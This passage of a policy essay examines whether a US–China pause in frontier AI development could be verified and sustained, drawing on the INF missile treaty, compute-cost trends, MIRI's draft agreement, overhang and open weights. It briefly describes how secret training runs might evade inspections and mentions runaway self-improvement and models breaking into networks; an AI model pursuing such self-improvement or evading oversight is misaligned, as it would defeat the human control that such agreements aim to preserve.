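4. For thirteen years, each side could demand a fixed number of visits at short notice, starting with 20 a year.
5. Inspectors from each country lived beside a missile factory in the other and checked what came out of its gates.

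The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American inspectors used an X-ray machine to tell them apart without examining the whole design. AI inspectors could try the same approach. For example, a sealed device on a data centre's internal network might report only whether thousands of chips were exchanging data in the way large training runs require. Both sides would have to be sure nobody could tamper with the device or use it to spy.

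A delay in AI development would be harder to verify than the missile treaty was. A missile is a large object with one purpose, and after the treaty's deadline a single one was proof of a violation. Chips have many legal uses, so inspectors would have to identify a forbidden use among permitted ones. Anthropic concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

Random inspections are also less likely to catch a secret training run than a hidden missile, because the run may last only weeks. Suppose a country has 50 sites and inspectors visit ten of them each year, chosen at random. If the country keeps a banned missile at one site, inspectors have a 20% chance of visiting that site each year. If it carries out a secret six-week training run there instead, only about one of the ten visits will fall within those weeks, so the chance of catching the run is about 2%. Power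 and network records could reveal the run later if the operator had not falsified them, but by then the developer would have the model and could copy it to another country. So an AI agreement needs continuous monitoring far more than the missile treaty did.

Cheating on a delay would probably also bring a larger reward than cheating on a nuclear arms agreement. A company that secretly trained a much stronger model during the delay could, in Anthropic's words, "inherit the lead", while a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons.

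Anthropic also objects that such arrangements took decades to build, both the machinery and the trust, and adds, "We don't have that long." The missile talks began in 1981 and took six years, with a break after 1983, which is longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

The treaty's end is even less encouraging. The right to inspect expired in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. Detecting a violation had not brought Russia back into compliance, and the main remaining response was to leave the treaty. An AI agreement would need a response short of withdrawal, such as an automatic right to extra inspections when one side raised a suspicion, because withdrawal would restart the race.

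### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Axios reported in July that American officials and companies fear slowing down alone would let China take the lead in frontier AI, particularly as its open-weight models catch up. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

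The evidence supports using this argument against a long American halt that China doesn't join. The best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, so Chinese developers could pass them during a year-long halt. The argument is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. Chhabra called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap, and Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If both are right, the United States has some room to slow down. Bessent has a reason to say that export controls are working, but a chip shortage would limit Chinese developers even if American developers stopped training. Goldstein concludes that the American advantage may not last, because it rests mainly on access to computing power and China is determined to catch up on that.

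Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as the lead over China allows, and protecting that lead with tighter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He would still seek coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but he considers a far-reaching global agreement unlikely.

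Chip controls give American companies time, but they also make a slowdown look to Beijing like a way of holding China back. China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling on all parties to work together. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen summit. If China agreed to a delay while the controls stayed in place, it would be accepting limits on its models as well as its chips. American negotiators could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the United States couldn't easily get the chips back if the agreement failed.

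### Do both governments fear losing control?

The two governments could agree to a delay without trusting each other if each feared what AI might do to its own country. Chinese leaders show some sign of this fear. Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Castillo and Chan reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He had little need to impress Americans, and his ministry would be among the first to worry about a model that broke into Chinese networks. But he may have been thinking of foreign hackers as much as of models acting on their own.

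China's official position is that countries should govern AI together. Xi has called for a global framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Beijing has also been building partnerships, which 28 nations joined at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times. None of this commits China to delaying a model, and publishing models openly is hard to reconcile with delaying them.

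Washington has also sent mixed signals. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, and said during the Shenzhen summit that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. But his administration agreed to the hotline, and Bessent wants humans to stay in command of the technology. Many of the Americans who most clearly fear losing control of AI run or work for AI companies and can't sign a treaty.

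Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking. Goldstein writes that China is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American advantage. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington sought the September talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Both suspicions could be partly true, but a government that wants to win can also fear losing control of the AI it is building.

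Statements are easy to make, so actions would be better evidence. China could order a company to hold back a model that had failed a test, or the United States could invite foreign inspectors into an American data centre. The closest Chinese example is Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data, but Moonshot announced this as its own decision. The September and November agreements set up ways for the two countries to talk but gave neither the right to inspect the other's data centres.

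## How long could a delay last as compute becomes cheaper?

A country that hid a small AI project during an agreed delay would gain little at first, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. But the same project could achieve more each year, as better chips provide more computation per dollar and better training methods and data reduce the computation needed for a model of a given ability. These trends hardly matter over six weeks, but over several years they can make it possible for people whom nobody is monitoring to train a forbidden model.

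### How fast the cost falls

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI uses estimated purchase prices and the makers' stated peak performance, so a developer's real savings may differ.

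Improvement in methods is much harder to measure. Researchers typically pick a level of ability, list the models that have reached it, and work out how quickly the computation needed to train them has fallen. But developers often don't publish how much computation they used, so a trend may be based on only a handful of models. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and developers can train models to do well on them.

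The results vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that a model of the same ability needs about 3.5 times less computation after a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate six times less with their main method and ten times less with another. The highest figure, about 60 times, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This figure applies to developers catching up with an ability that somebody else has already reached, and it depends on subjective weights.

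Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence. The author's best guess is tenfold a year. The author puts an 80% chance on the true rate being between twofold and 50-fold, and warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

The combined effect of the two trends is their product. If chips give 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year and methods improve tenfold, the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of 14.9 a year. The table applies this calculation to a training run that costs $1 billion today, with the same chip trend in every row.

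| Yearly improvement in methods | Cost after six weeks | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $882 million | $336 million | $38 million |
| 3 times | $841 million | $224 million | $11 million |
| 10 times | $732 million | $67 million | $300,000 |
| 50 times | $608 million | $13 million | $2,400 |

After six weeks the run is noticeably cheaper, but almost no one new can afford it. After three years, a medium-sized company could pay for it even in the slowest case, and at Epoch AI's best guess a wealthy individual could. The bottom row is hard to believe, and mainly shows that a three-year projection deserves little trust when the yearly rate is so uncertain.

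The table also understates the difficulty for a newcomer. It includes only the computing cost of the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments. A newcomer would also need to know the best methods, which leading developers have reason to keep secret.

### Why a fixed limit doesn't hold

Regulators like to limit the computation in a training run because they can measure it in advance, when nobody can yet reliably tell what the model will be able to do. But as methods improve, a run just under a fixed limit produces a more and more capable model. To stop capability from rising, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after a little over four. If they improve tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 10²² after two.

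Better methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but regulators may want to raise it so that they have fewer models to examine. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed that level by 2030.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed proposals for a long delay, a draft agreement by four MIRI researchers. It would stop development for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in all other countries. People could keep using existing models.

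| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors on site both agree |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

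These limits are low. In a post explaining them, MIRI estimated that a training run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about a million dollars. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. MIRI set its limits well below the frontier because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

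The limit on clusters is meant to support the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within the cluster limit could break the training ban only very slowly. Better training methods would undo this protection. The next table shows how long the same 16 chips would need to produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began.

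| Time since the agreement began | If methods improve 3 times a year | If they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 730 days | 730 days |
| One year | 243 days | 73 days |
| Two years | 81 days | 7 days |
| Three years | 27 days | Under a day |

The agreement would therefore have to cover smaller clusters too, and inspectors would struggle to find them. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that it may have to drop to eight. MIRI concedes that even 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". If Epoch AI's trend continues, the equivalent of 16 H100s will cost about $150,000 in 2028, and monitoring will become harder because many more people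 will be able to own a cluster of that size.

The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China must both agree. A government that was falling behind, or that thought the danger was exaggerated, could refuse.

Scher and colleagues also want to slow improvements in methods. Their draft would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. This seems feasible to Scher and colleagues because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

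A single discovery could still disrupt the arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. At a threefold improvement per year, that is nearly two years of progress at once.

A short delay doesn't need such restrictions. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". Barnett also worked on the draft agreement, so this refines MIRI's position and doesn't independently support it. The argument does fit the arithmetic, though. At a tenfold yearly improvement, the computation needed for a given ability falls by about a quarter in six weeks, which a modest safety margin in the limit would cover.

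### The price of a long halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply will persuade only those who think somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon. Others will see the agreement as accepting definite intrusions now to protect against a remote danger.

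Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* but doubts that a halt could last for decades. Carlsmith points out that many countries and companies could develop AI unsafely, that new political leaders may abandon an agreement, and that research on methods is hard to verify. Carlsmith also worries that enforcing a halt would concentrate power. A halt to nearly all AI research may also stop the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. MIRI's draft permits exceptions for safety evaluations, but much alignment work involves training models.

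Delay would also mean more deaths if safe superintelligence would save lives. Carlsmith works through a simple case in which it would end all ordinary deaths, now about 0.75% of people a year, and remove other threats to humanity's survival, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1% a year. Even then, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks restraint could easily reduce the risk that much for several years, though maybe not for decades. This is a good argument for reviewing a halt regularly and ending it once further delay no longer makes AI much safer.

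### What still favours a delay

Training frontier models is getting more expensive even as compute becomes cheaper. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports. That sum covers much more than one training run, but it gives a sense of how much it costs to compete at the frontier. Most countries and companies still couldn't afford to break a delay that only prohibited going beyond today's best models.

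The concentrated supply of new chips gives governments another advantage. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory used with them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

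Chips already sold are harder to trace, and the number in small, scattered clusters keeps growing. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now and to encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. This would cost far less than a halt and would make a later halt easier to enforce.

A halt might also slow the improvement in methods, even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in very small runs, but 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. The paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolated (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefit grows in this way. If the benefit of a better method grows with the size of the run,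 much of the apparent progress in methods may come from developers using more computation each year. That part of the progress would stop if nobody could train larger models.

The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ operations and extended their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* contains a theoretical model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone. If AI agents can do most AI research, they could keep improving methods on existing chips throughout a halt in training.

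### When the halt ends

Chipmakers might keep making better chips during a halt, and companies keep buying them to serve customers. When the halt ended, developers could use all those chips for training at once. Specialists call this stored-up potential an overhang.

*Cruxes for overhang*, a LessWrong post, describes two extreme possibilities. After a halt, developers might jump straight to where they would have been without it, or they might resume at their old pace from where they stopped. If training computation would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, a full jump would mean that the first big run after a six-week halt used about 20% more computation than the run expected when the halt began. After a one-year halt it would use five times as much, and after three years 125 times. The outcome would probably fall between the two extremes, because a company with five times as many chips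 can start a bigger run immediately but still has to learn how to make it work.

A jump is dangerous because developers would skip the intermediate models, on which they might have found new faults while the stakes were lower. The halt may still have been useful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* reasonably argues that the jump is a side effect of the delay, and that anyone who thinks it outweighs the time gained has to show why. There is also little precedent for such a jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a 2023 forum post, concludes that there are none.

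The danger is greater if an agreement collapses than if it ends in an orderly way. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one training run as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, it would reach their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. A government that left the agreement with such a site intact would give others almost no time to respond.

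Under the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by restraining software while they keep building data centres, which would make the overhang very large. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if the deal broke down. Total computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033, and about 100 times greater again by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Better methods that companies had discovered but were forbidden to use would add to the jump.

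Forethought would rather freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres worth trillions. However, better software leaks to secret projects much more easily than hardware does. MIRI's draft is meant to restrain both software and hardware, and would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production. This would leave a smaller overhang but make the agreement even more expensive.

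### Copying a stronger model

Distillation (training one model on the answers of another, its "teacher") lets developers reach a known ability with far less computation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. Researchers usually count only the computation spent on the smaller model. If regulators did the same, the smaller model could fall well below a computation limit that its teacher had exceeded.

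Copying existing models mostly helps followers catch up. Epoch AI notes that copying doesn't by itself let developers surpass what their largest training runs can achieve. It is a serious problem for a company that stops alone, because rivals can use its existing models to close the gap. If every leading developer has stopped, copying spreads the abilities of today's best models to more people without raising the highest level of ability.

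Delaying a model's release can block this route better than delaying training. A developer that halts training but keeps selling its best model still lets rivals collect that model's answers. If it instead withholds a dangerous new model from customers, rivals can't copy that model unless someone steals it or its output.

### Releasing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), others can run the model without training one themselves. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An agreement that limits only training would not stop people from using such a model.

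The agreement MIRI drafted can't stop people from running models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many with open weights. The ban on further training above 10²³ operations is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models. The draft relies on the judgement that the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous enough to need stronger controls. Governments that signed a similar agreement now would have to make that judgement again for much more capable models.

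Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem either, even if its developer never published it. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett says nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that all of them are gone. Because copies could remain, inspectors would have to monitor the models people run as well as the ones they train, and running a model takes a far smaller cluster than training it.

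A six-week delay gives a developer time to test a model further before publishing its weights. During a delay lasting years, a single release could put a model beyond control. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models that run on a consumer graphics card have been matching frontier models' performance within a year.
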